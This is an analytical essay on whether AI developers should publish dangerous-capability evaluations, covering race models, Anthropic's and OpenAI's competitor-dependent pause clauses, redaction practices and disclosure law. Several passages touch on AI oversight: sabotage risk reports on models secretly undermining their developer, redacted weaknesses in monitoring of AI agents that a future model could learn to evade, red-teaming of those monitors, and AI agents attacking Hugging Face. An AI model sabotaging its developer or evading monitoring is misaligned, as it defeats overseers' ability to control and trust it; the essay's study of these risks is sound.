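Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's earlier policy set out the safeguards each capability level required and included a commitment to pause. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced this with commitments that depend on competitors. It reasoned that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

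The current version, from July 2026, covers three situations. The one that has drawn the most attention applies when Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk of catastrophe, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

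In the second situation, every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic then promises to "meet or exceed the overall risk reduction posture of these competitors", and to delay its own models until it does. If a single competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay its models.

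These commitments depend on information that rivals may not provide, and Anthropic admits that it will often have too little to know which situation applies. The duty to wait weakens if a competitor publishes impressive results, because Anthropic's lead then looks smaller. It may also not apply when the competitor publishes nothing, since Anthropic may lack the clear evidence that it is ahead. The commitments are strongest when competitors are visibly far behind or can demonstrate strong safeguards. Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing in other cases.

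A rival's Critical rating in hacking would also be only indirect evidence for these purposes, because Anthropic ties "highly capable" to its AI research threshold. The November disclosure in the S-1 was important for the same reason. If Anthropic expects its coming models to meet that threshold, the part of the clause about its own capability looks close to satisfied, which leaves the question of whether any competitor is close behind.

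Amodei's estimate suggests that some competitors are close behind. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Amodei described the leading American companies as often only a few months apart, and Chinese models as generally six to 12 months behind American ones. With gaps that small, Anthropic would struggle to show clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, so the clause probably doesn't oblige it to wait. It delayed pre-training its next model from November to January anyway, and Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the decision.

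OpenAI has faced the same lack of information. InfoCom reports that the company described its pause in training and evaluating its most capable models as a competitive disadvantage, which it accepted without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

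## Does knowing a rival's capability level make a race more dangerous?

OpenAI could have weighed its pause more easily if it had known how far along its rivals were. If they were far behind, it would have seen little to lose by pausing, but if one was about to overtake it, it might have ended the pause. Publishing a capability level can therefore change how careful rivals are, even if it doesn't help them build better models. Researchers have built several mathematical models of such races, and in one of the earliest, everyone is safer when the developers know less.

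### A race that the highest score wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random from 0 to m with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

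A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus e if another team's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity, and it measures how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. When m is large, capability matters much more than cutting corners, since a team can gain at most one point by dropping all its precautions.

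Suppose two teams know each other's levels, the gap between them is 0.3, and e is 0.5. If the leader chose complete safety, the other team could win by lowering its own safety to just under 0.7, for a payoff of almost 0.7 instead of the 0.5 it would get from losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety to 0.6, where the other team no longer gains by undercutting it. The other team would then need safety below 0.3 to win, so its payoff would be below the 0.3 it can expect from losing (0.6 times 0.5). In general, the leader chooses a safety level equal to the gap divided by e, or complete safety if the gap is larger than e.

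If each team knows only its own capability level, c, it chooses a safety level of c/(1 + e), or complete safety if c is larger than 1 + e. A strong team expects to win without taking risks, while a weak team takes risks but usually loses, so its risky AI rarely gets built.

For example, suppose two teams have capabilities of 3 and 2.7, where m is 4 and e is 1. If they know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If they don't, both choose complete safety and there is no risk. Averaged over all possible pairs, the risk is about 23% when capabilities are public and 8% when they are private. When they are public, the leader chooses less than complete safety whenever the gap is below 1, which happens in about 44% of races. When they are private, the winner does so only if both teams are below 2, which happens in 25% of races.

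The table applies the formulas to other cases.

| Teams | e | m | Risk if all levels are public | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if nobody knows any level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 23% | 8% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 12% | 5% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 42% | 56% | 0% |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 45% | 33% | 20% |

Public capability levels can be as safe as private ones, or safer. When m is 1 and the teams mind losing as much as they mind a disaster, they take the same large risks whether or not they know each other's levels. With the same m, public levels are safer if the teams mind losing less. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share more when capability and enmity are both low and keep their knowledge to themselves otherwise, although they admit that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

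The last column of the table is the safest in every row, but it requires that teams not know their own capability levels. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were close to this, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Dangerous-capability evaluations remove some of that ignorance even if nobody publishes them. In the first row, the risk rises from 0% to 8% when teams know their own levels. This is a poor argument against testing, because the model leaves out the main reason to test, to find out which precautions an AI needs.

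### When a small lead isn't decisive

In the earlier model, the slightest advantage in score guarantees a win. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a dangerous military technology, where a higher score only improves a state's chance of winning. The size of the improvement depends on a parameter called decisiveness. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins 50% of the time if decisiveness is 0, 62% if it is 5 and 88% if it is 20. As decisiveness rises without limit, the model becomes the same as the earlier one.

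Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that disclosure can make a race either safer or more dangerous. If states discover that they are far apart in capability, the weaker one has little reason to take risks and the stronger one has little to fear. If they discover that they are close, both may cut corners on safety. Disclosure can also make the race safer in the earlier model. If e is 1 and the two capabilities are 1.2 and 0.1, the stronger team chooses a safety level of only 0.6 when it doesn't know its rival's capability, but complete safety when it does.

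Which effect is larger depends on decisiveness. When two states know they are nearly tied, a slightly better score improves a state's chances of winning a lot if the race is decisive, but much less if luck matters. As decisiveness falls, these states therefore increase their caution more quickly than states that know only their own level. In the main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is above about 6.

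The exact switching point depends on the numbers chosen for the example. With enmity at 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49% whether levels are public or private. Because the two risks start out about equal, a moderate amount of luck is enough to make openness safer. If the maximum capability were 4, secrecy would start with a large advantage.

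Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with cases from the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged that belief. When the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had four. By 1965 it had built more than 1,000. Here secrecy and bluffing sped up a race that accurate information might have slowed. But accurate information sped up the race to launch satellites. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Americans learned that a rival they had underestimated was slightly ahead, and they hurried to launch their own satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build any.

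These cases fit the model, but they mostly show countries spending more and moving faster. Only some give much evidence about whether anyone took fewer precautions, which is the choice the model describes. The cases were also chosen as illustrations, so they don't test the model.

It is hard to say how decisive the race between AI developers is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a technology is a new version of an existing one and researchers can predict what extra effort will achieve. Scaling up language models fits that description fairly well. But the lead often changes hands, and customers buy from several companies at once, so a developer that is a month behind hasn't lost much. That could change if AI starts to do most of the research, because a small lead might then grow by itself. Openness probably does limited harm in today's race, but it may do more in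 a race to automate AI research.

The gap between developers is easier to judge. The leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so disclosure between them will mostly reveal that they are close. A distant follower is more likely to be calmed by what it learns, unless it treats the news as a reason to catch up.

### Seeing that a rival has slowed down

In both models, each side chooses its precautions once. Real developers can watch each other for years and respond, so knowing about a rival can also help them cooperate.

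That possibility depends on what kind of race it is. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so watching its rival won't persuade it to stop. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is instead a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but each holds back only if it expects the other to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that either kind of race can arise, depending on the capability gap and on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing.

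*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes two AI executives whose remarks fit a trust dilemma. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei agreed but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Neither executive risked anything by saying this, since nobody was offering such an agreement.

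In one model, two firms advance at a fixed speed until they decide to stop for good. The further the leading firm gets, the higher the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit. Beyond a certain level of technology, even a firm left alone in the race would rather stop, so a firm that stops there knows that its rival will follow.

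The limit can disappear if firms learn about each other slowly. A firm that has stopped loses ground to a rival that hasn't noticed, and the rival's continued progress prolongs the risk of disaster. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race forever, making disaster certain.

Quicker detection doesn't always help, though. When firms only moderately trust their rivals to be rational enough to stop, it can tempt each of them to wait to see the other stop first. A modest improvement in transparency can then undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped early, while a larger improvement restores it. In issue 468 of his newsletter *Import AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) took the paper's key conclusion to be that avoiding disaster depends on firms' ability to trust each other.

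In September the same two economists published a model that fits AI developers better, because firms can slow down and speed up again. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, firms race. At intermediate levels they might either race or keep pace with safety research, and if the danger is high enough, there is no equilibrium in which both firms always race.

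The model also covers capabilities that a firm hides until deployment, which make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose two firms have agreed to keep pace with safety research, which moves at half the speed at which they could develop capabilities. If one secretly races for six months before the other can see it, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work. If the other could see it after one month, the lead would be only about two weeks.

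Armstrong and colleagues warn against revealing capability levels, while Fudenberg and Koh stress transparency about internal capabilities. Their conclusions differ mainly because rivals in Fudenberg and Koh's model can punish a firm for racing. Rivals who cannot expect to restrain each other mostly use knowledge of the gap to decide when to take risks, but rivals who are trying to restrain each other need to know whether the others are holding back.

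A system card published on release day is a poor way to inform a rival that wants to match the developer's pace. To match Anthropic's, a rival would have needed to know about Mythos Preview by February, when staff began using it.

### Why rivals may not believe a warning

A developer that publishes an alarming result may want its rivals to slow down because the risk is real or because it is competing with them, and the rivals can't easily tell which.

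*A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper, studies two competing laboratories that each have a private system for detecting dangers. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Fear of losing its position leads each laboratory to set too high a risk threshold for acting, so even a compelling warning fails to get both to act. Disclosing only the evidence that makes a warning look more severe can also undermine trust in what the laboratories share.

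A developer that suspects a rival of issuing false warnings will give those warnings less weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that current models carry some severe risk, and that a rival that had found the risk would always report it. If a rival that had found nothing would still warn half the time, a warning increases the developer's estimate only to 33%. If such a rival would warn one time in ten, the estimate rises to 71%. A developer that starts a safety project only above 50% would ignore the first warning and act on the second, even if the rival had found the same risk both times.

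Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview gave rivals some reason for suspicion, because its claim about finding flaws held up less well than its claim about exploiting them. Anthropic may have believed both, but a rival that remembers the weaker claim may discount the next warning, even if it is accurate.

The 2026 paper concludes that a warning is most credible to rivals that are close to verifying the evidence for themselves. Those rivals are also close in capability, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, close rivals are the ones that cut corners on safety when they see each other's capability levels. The developers most likely to believe a warning may therefore also have the strongest reason to race.

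A real accident would be harder to fake than a test result. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) nevertheless predicts that a limited disaster would do little to slow a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, because players might see that the danger was greater than they had thought and still want to finish first. The paper also predicts that such a disaster could speed up the race if players rated their own chances above their rival's. It would help only if it led to something like liability rules that changed the payoffs. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, greater danger does encourage restraint, partly because firms there earn profits year after year and have something to lose.

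### The dispute over training in secret

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He used AGI to mean a system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He guessed that companies typically announce a frontier capability three to nine months after it first exists, and expected them to keep AGI secret for longer because they would fear a public backlash, a government shutdown and competitors racing harder to catch up. He argued that a few dozen people would then decide whether the system was safe, and almost nobody else would be in a position to notice a mistake.

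Kokotajlo had once opposed openness because he thought it would cause an intense race, which someone who cut corners on safety might win. He changed his mind because he came to believe that the race was happening anyway and that rivals would go "pretty much as hard as they can regardless." He also expected the Chinese government to find out whatever American companies did. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project hid the atomic bomb from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

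Kokotajlo wanted companies that reached certain benchmark scores to publish their best internal results on every capability that matters. They would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models they were using internally, and publish a safety case, an argument that their systems are not endangering the public. Employees could criticise the safety case without asking permission. Kokotajlo admitted that these policies would tell bad actors some things sooner, but he thought people exaggerated that drawback and that having many more people study the models would outweigh it. He said he wasn't confident about the policies.

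Critics doubted that the harm was small. One worry is that American companies probably can't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so a company might be able to keep a secret from competitors that it could never keep from a foreign government. Publishing internal results could then intensify the race among American companies and help developers of open-weight models, even if China learned nothing new. Another worry is that openness favours reckless companies. If the companies that guard their secrets best also spend the most on safety, it might be better for information to flow from reckless companies to careful ones than the other way.

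Supporters of disclosure answered that people in the industry and their investors already have a fair idea of what is happening, while the public and officials can dismiss it as hype until a credible source confirms it. Secrecy, they argued, mostly keeps results from the people who might intervene. Both sides seemed to accept that much depends on whether companies would spend more on safety if their competitors were further behind.

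Kokotajlo's main premise resembles one case in the race model. When m is close to zero, teams take almost no precautions whether or not they know each other's capabilities, so that information can't make things much worse. Similarly, if developers were already racing as hard as possible, publishing evaluations would add little danger. But OpenAI has since paused training and Anthropic has delayed its next model, so at least some developers could still become less cautious. That makes the critics' worry more plausible than it looked in 2025. It doesn't show that disclosure would have made these two companies less cautious, since both publish far more than most of their rivals and still slowed down.

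The oversight part of the argument still holds despite this objection. If rivals would speed up after learning about an internal model, there is a case for telling officials or outside researchers first, but not for keeping the model secret from everyone.

### What the models leave out

For dangerous-capability evaluations, the models' largest omission is probably that a published result can reveal both how strong a competitor is and how dangerous the technology is. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, everyone already knows the danger, and disclosure reveals only each competitor's strength. When OpenAI placed Astra at Critical, other developers learned something about OpenAI's lead and about what models of that strength could do to well-protected systems. Learning about the lead might make them hurry, while learning about the danger might make them careful. None of the models includes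 both effects, although Fudenberg and Koh show that more danger favours restraint when firms can respond to each other.

The earlier models also fix each competitor's capability in advance. A team can cut precautions to win, but it can't hire more researchers or buy more chips, so the models leave out rivals that raise their budgets after learning a capability is feasible. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the states they model have fixed budgets and can't choose whether to enter the race, disclose their levels or spy. Real developers choose what to publish and sometimes exaggerate. They can also test most of their rivals' released AI models, so the distinction between private and public capability levels applies mainly to internal systems.

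Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that if the loser's precautions matter too, the race becomes more dangerous regardless of how much the states know about each other. Their assumption seems closer to the present situation, in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before any company had won the race. The models also leave out governments, customers and courts, which can punish a developer for carelessness that a published result exposes.

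Experiments with people don't fill these gaps. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes exercises in which players acted as competitors in an AI race. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events across all the games. Victims often didn't know about the theft, and they frequently discovered late in the game that their lead might be worthless. This suggests that people expect secrecy to fail and that a developer relying on it may be overestimating its lead. But players face no real consequences, so they may steal more readily than companies do.

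The best real-world evidence that rivals' capability levels affect caution comes from the clauses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies that depend on competitors. Anthropic's promise to delay, which lapses once it loses its lead, closely resembles the leader's rule in the public race, where safety falls as the gap closes. The companies wrote these clauses because they expected competition to affect how cautious they could be. But the clauses don't show that published test results, rather than products on sale, would trigger them.

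The responses to Mythos Preview don't settle the question either. OpenAI released new cyber models quickly, but no public record shows that it skipped a test or weakened a safeguard to save time. The pauses over the summer came during a very close race, which suggests that close rivals don't always cut corners. But they also followed serious incidents inside the company that paused, so its own experience of the danger may have mattered more than what it knew about competitors.

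A clearer case would be a developer that lowered a safeguard and cited a rival's published result as the reason. OpenAI would have to acknowledge such a change publicly, and it doesn't seem to have done so yet.

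## What do developers delay, leave out or redact?

A developer that doesn't want rivals to know how capable its model is can delay its report, remove parts of it, or not publish one. Companies have done all three, often for reasons that had little to do with rivals.

### Late and missing reports

In 2023, Google, OpenAI and other companies promised the White House that they would publish reports on "all new significant model public releases". *We need to know what's happening with AI*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes how Google and OpenAI fell short of this in spring 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March but published information about its safety testing only in mid-April. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April with no system card, saying it wasn't a frontier model. Some people defended Google by pointing out that the promise set no deadline.

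xAI launched Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a system card, and safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. It published a card on 20 August.

These gaps kept very little from competitors, who could use all three models. The public lost more, because for weeks nobody outside Google could tell whether it had tested Gemini for dangerous capabilities, while the company was warning that Gemini might soon reach its cybersecurity threshold. Haste seems to explain the gaps better than secrecy does.

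Delaying evaluation results hides more from rivals when the model isn't yet on sale. OpenAI published Astra's full scores almost four weeks after its first warning about the model, and until then rivals had to plan around the warning without a number.

A developer can hardly assess the risk from an internal model in a safety report without revealing that the model exists. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers models that Anthropic runs only internally. It was the first in a series that the company expects to continue every three to six months. The August edition, which Anthropic partly redacted, revealed a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns in latest AI risk report* (2026).

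### Why developers remove parts of a report

Publishing a test's questions and correct answers could help a reader cause harm. A good biology test, for example, asks how to solve the practical problems that stop beginners from producing a pathogen. A developer can publish the score and keep the test private, but this hides almost nothing from rivals, because the score reveals the model's capability.

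Developers also withhold details that would help someone get around their safeguards. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges gaps in how it monitors AI agents working on its own systems, but it describes certain weaknesses only in the unredacted version. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, Anthropic wanted to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A future model trained on these details could learn how to avoid the monitoring, a danger that Charnock and colleagues also raise. They mention that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

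Finally, a developer may withhold information to protect its trade secrets. Anthropic, for example, left the explanation for its faster progress out of the Mythos Preview card, calling it "research-sensitive". This is the only kind of removal aimed at rivals, and outsiders have the most reason to distrust it because the developer benefits directly.

### Can a reader tell which reason applies?

Readers usually have to guess what developers delay, leave out or redact. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, assesses the risk that the model would secretly undermine the company's work. In a note at the front, Anthropic explains that it removed text that would "directly increase misuse-related risk" or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. It doesn't specify which reason applies to each redaction, so readers can't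 tell whether a missing passage was dangerous or commercially sensitive.

Anthropic let its technical staff read the removed text and asked internal and external reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) confirms that METR received the unredacted report. METR judged the five redacted passages on their scope, justification, balance and materiality. METR (2025) had reviewed an earlier pilot report in a similar way. *Summary and Comments on Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, a post on the forum LessWrong, praises the pilot for making clear which of Anthropic's beliefs rested on redacted evidence, so readers who can't see that evidence can give those beliefs less weight.

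One entry in the contents list of the February Risk Report reads only "[Appendix redacted]", so even the appendix's subject is secret. Its position between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights is only weak evidence that it concerns security.

Anthropic had Claude review its August report and published Claude's criticisms. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one criticism concerned an incident Anthropic had redacted in full. Claude rated the incident among the most informative about whether the company's models are aligned, and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

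Knowing what kind of content was removed can help readers infer why. When METR published its evaluation of GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, who commented on METR's behalf, listed what it had redacted: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. The reasoning extracts seem to have been redacted for competitive reasons, because rivals can train on such records, though Sato didn't include a reason for each item in his list. He said the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions.

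The note on monitoring weaknesses is the clearest of these because it explains what kind of information is missing and why. It also reveals almost nothing useful to rivals, who can already assume that any company's monitoring has weaknesses.

### What the law allows

Two American states and the European Union now have rules on what a developer may remove. The table compares California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended in March 2026, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code for companies that make general-purpose AI models. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a law firm's summary.

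| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the developer must publish | "Before, or concurrently with" deployment | The same | "If and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks" |
| What it must publish about its tests | Summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results | The same | "High-level descriptions" of the results, in a summary of the full report |
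| What it may remove | Whatever is "necessary to protect" its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to obey other laws | The same | Anything that would undermine safety or security measures, and "sensitive commercial information" |
| What it must explain | The "character and justification of the redaction" | The same | Nothing, in the measure on public summaries |

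The Code and both American laws accept every reason described above, including competition. The American laws also require developers to explain their redactions, but only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". This exception makes sense because a full explanation could give the secret away. If a developer wrote that it had removed a passage about a new method for training models to find software flaws, rivals would learn that the method exists. The exception also lets developers write something as vague as Anthropic's note on the sabotage report, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years.

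Trade secrets are the broadest permitted ground for withholding information. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) explains that almost any information can qualify if a company keeps it secret and it is commercially valuable because of that secrecy. Even the fact that a developer has achieved a capability might count. Hattingh also describes a hypothetical developer with a new, efficient testing procedure that competitors could reconstruct from its basic idea. The developer could remove the whole description and still comply. This is the hardest case for this report's question because the same description contains both the safety information and the competitive information.

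Hattingh expects developers to stretch the category of trade secrets, since nobody tests a trade-secret claim until it reaches a court. He proposed barring developers from using trade secrecy to withhold what the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, and that states have a procedure for contesting redactions. He was writing about draft bills, but the redaction clauses that California and New York enacted contain neither proposal. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to publish a compliant document and up to $3 million for later ones. These penalties might offer a way to challenge an unjustified redaction.

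States may find it difficult to add stricter disclosure rules later. American law treats trade secrets as property, and Hattingh describes how the Supreme Court, in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto, stopped the Environmental Protection Agency from publishing pesticide data that it had promised to keep secret. In 2002 a federal appeals court protected tobacco companies' ingredient lists even though no one had explicitly promised to keep them secret. If AI developers grow used to withholding capability results, a court might decide that they were entitled to expect secrecy. Developers were also unsure at first what the rules meant. Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) reported that they were still working out how to protect trade secrets six weeks after the governor signed SB 53.

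The laws would have changed the 2025 cases. In California, a card published weeks after a new frontier model is now too late. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 would also have to be more precise, because SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Outsiders usually can't measure that figure.

### What silence reveals

In 1981 two economists, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, separately showed why a seller with good news loses by keeping quiet. Suppose a third of developers have a cybersecurity model worth 20 to customers, a third have one worth 14 and a third have one worth 2. Customers know this but can't tell the models apart unless developers publish test results. Publishing is free, and anyone can check the results.

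Suppose equal numbers of developers have models worth 20, 14 and 2 to customers. If nobody publishes, customers will pay the average, 12. Developers with the best models therefore publish and get 20. A silent developer's model must then be worth 14 or 2, so customers will pay only 8 for it, and developers in the middle publish too. Only the weakest stay silent, and customers correctly infer that their models are worth 2. Economists call this process unraveling.

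This argument's assumptions fit AI developers badly because rivals learn from what a developer publishes. It therefore doesn't show that laws requiring developers to publish dangerous-capability results are unnecessary. Suppose publishing lowers a developer's payoff by 7. A developer with a model worth 20 still nets 13, more than the average of 12 it would get by staying silent, so it publishes. Staying silent is then worth 8 to the remaining developers, and one with a model worth 14 would net only 7 by publishing. The process can stop there, with decent models as well as bad ones among those whose results stay unpublished. Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, made a similar point about companies in general in 1983.

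Developers also have more than one audience. A high cyber score appeals to customers who want to find software flaws but worries officials concerned about attacks. Suppose the government would suspend the strongest models if it saw their results, leaving their developers with nothing. Those developers would withhold their results, as would the developers of the weakest models. A model with unpublished results would then be worth 11 on average, so developers in the middle would publish and get 14. Only middling results would appear, and a rival that took missing results as a sign of weakness could underestimate the best model in the industry.

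A developer may also be silent because it hasn't run the tests. If half of all developers haven't, and publishing is free again, developers whose tested models are worth 20 or 14 publish. Those whose tested models are worth 2 stay silent, and because customers can't tell them from developers that haven't tested, they will pay 9.5 for a silent developer's model instead of 2. Ronald Dye, another accounting researcher, worked out this kind of case in 1985. It fits the weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release fairly well, when silence could have meant bad results, unfinished tests or a slow approval process.

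Rivals also cannot check most claims about internal models. SB 53 helps a little by forbidding developers from making "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

Readers still draw conclusions from what a report omits. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) treated the August report as moderately good news, assuming that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it". He had expected mistakes at least as bad as those Anthropic admitted, but hadn't expected the company to admit them all. A developer that publishes embarrassing results can therefore earn some trust for the parts it redacts.

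### When a regular publisher stops

Silence reveals more when a developer usually publishes its test results. Its past reports show that it runs tests and can normally accept the downsides of publishing them, so a rival can look for a change that would explain the silence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new model in ten is a large jump in capability. If a developer skips the report for half of those jumps but for only 5% of its other models, a missing report raises the probability of a jump from 10% to about 53%. If it instead skips the report for 40% of its other models, the probability rises only to 12%. Most Chinese developers are closer to the second case, since they have never published much.

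A rival should still be cautious about drawing conclusions from a missing report, because the developer might have rushed the launch, changed its management, found a safety problem it didn't want to discuss, or regarded the model as a minor update, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1. If the model is on sale, the rival can test it to rule out some of these explanations, so a missing report would reveal the most about an internal model. Anthropic publishes its risk reports on a schedule, which makes a missing one easy to notice.

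Where developers have a legal duty to report, rivals can learn from a missing report. If a large developer released a model in California without a report, a rival could infer that, unless the company was breaking the law, it considered the model below the computing threshold or too similar to an earlier model to need one. The EU Code lets signatories skip the public summary for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model, so a missing summary might suggest that the developer sees no large increase in dangerous capability.

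Leaving out a single test can suggest that a model is highly capable. If a later Anthropic card left out the hacking-contest challenges, on which Mythos Preview got full marks, a rival would have more reason to think that the challenges had become too easy than that the model had failed them.

A developer can avoid sending these signals by withholding the same items every time, whether or not it has anything to hide. Intelligence agencies similarly give the same "neither confirm nor deny" response to routine and sensitive questions. The developer has to start doing this before it has a secret worth keeping, and until then the public goes without information that would have done little harm if published.

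## Can coarse or confidential reports inform overseers without informing rivals?

Withholding the same items every time keeps information from rivals, but also from regulators and the public. A developer can do better by publishing a less precise version of a result (coarsening) or by showing the full result to a few people who agree to keep it confidential.

### Publishing a less precise result

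Coarse reports help when overseers need less precision than rivals want. Suppose a developer scores its model from 0 to 100 on a hacking test, and its safety framework requires stronger safeguards above 60. A regulator checking whether those safeguards are required only has to know whether the score is above 60. A rival planning next year's budget would much prefer the exact score.

Suppose the rival initially considers every score equally likely. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible scores are spread, is then the width of the range divided by the square root of 12, or about 29 for a range of 100.

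| What the developer publishes | Scores still possible | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 100 | 29 |
| "Below 60" | 0 to 60 | 17 |
| "Above 60" | 60 to 100 | 12 |
| "Between 60 and 80" | 60 to 80 | 6 |
| The exact score | One | 0 |

"Above 60" removes 60% of the rival's uncertainty without giving a score. A rarer label reveals more. If the threshold were 90, "above 90" would cut the standard deviation of the rival's estimate to 3, while "below 90" would leave it at 26. Announcements that a model has reached the highest levels of a safety framework, such as OpenAI's Critical, therefore reveal the most to rivals, and they are also the ones overseers need most. Coarse reports also withhold useful detail from overseers, since an official preparing for the next threshold needs to know whether the model is at 61 or 89.

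Rivals can also see the date of an announcement. If a developer tests its models continuously and announces a crossing at once, rivals know that the score on that day is about 60. Suppose everyone knows that scores rise by about five points a month. If the developer instead tests and reports monthly, rivals can infer from its first "above 60" report that the score is between 60 and 65, with a standard deviation of 1.4. With quarterly reports, the range is 60 to 75 and the standard deviation is 4.3. A rival that didn't know the pace could work it out from two announcements, for example if one model passed 60 in March and its successor passed 80 in July.

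Developers can obscure when a model reached a capability level by reporting on a fixed schedule or by applying a label before they are sure the model meets the threshold. OpenAI's precautionary High label in cybersecurity had this effect, but it also made it harder for overseers to tell a precaution from a finding.

A coarse result can mislead overseers when the true figure is close to the threshold. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the confidential version, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two overall. METR calculated from the confidential figures that one of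 Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR suggested that describing the speed-up as "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". A reader who knew only that it was less than two might have guessed 1.5. Rounding seems better than reporting only which side of a threshold a result falls on. It would have hidden the difference between 1.9 and 2.1 from rivals, and a difference that small shouldn't change anyone's view of the risk.

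### Publishing later

Delaying publication also makes a result less informative to rivals, because the developer's models have usually improved by the time they read it. One common measure of progress is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI model can complete with a 50% success rate. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, estimates that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the developer's current task length would be about 1.7 times the published figure after a three-month delay, 2.8 times after six months and 8 times after a year.

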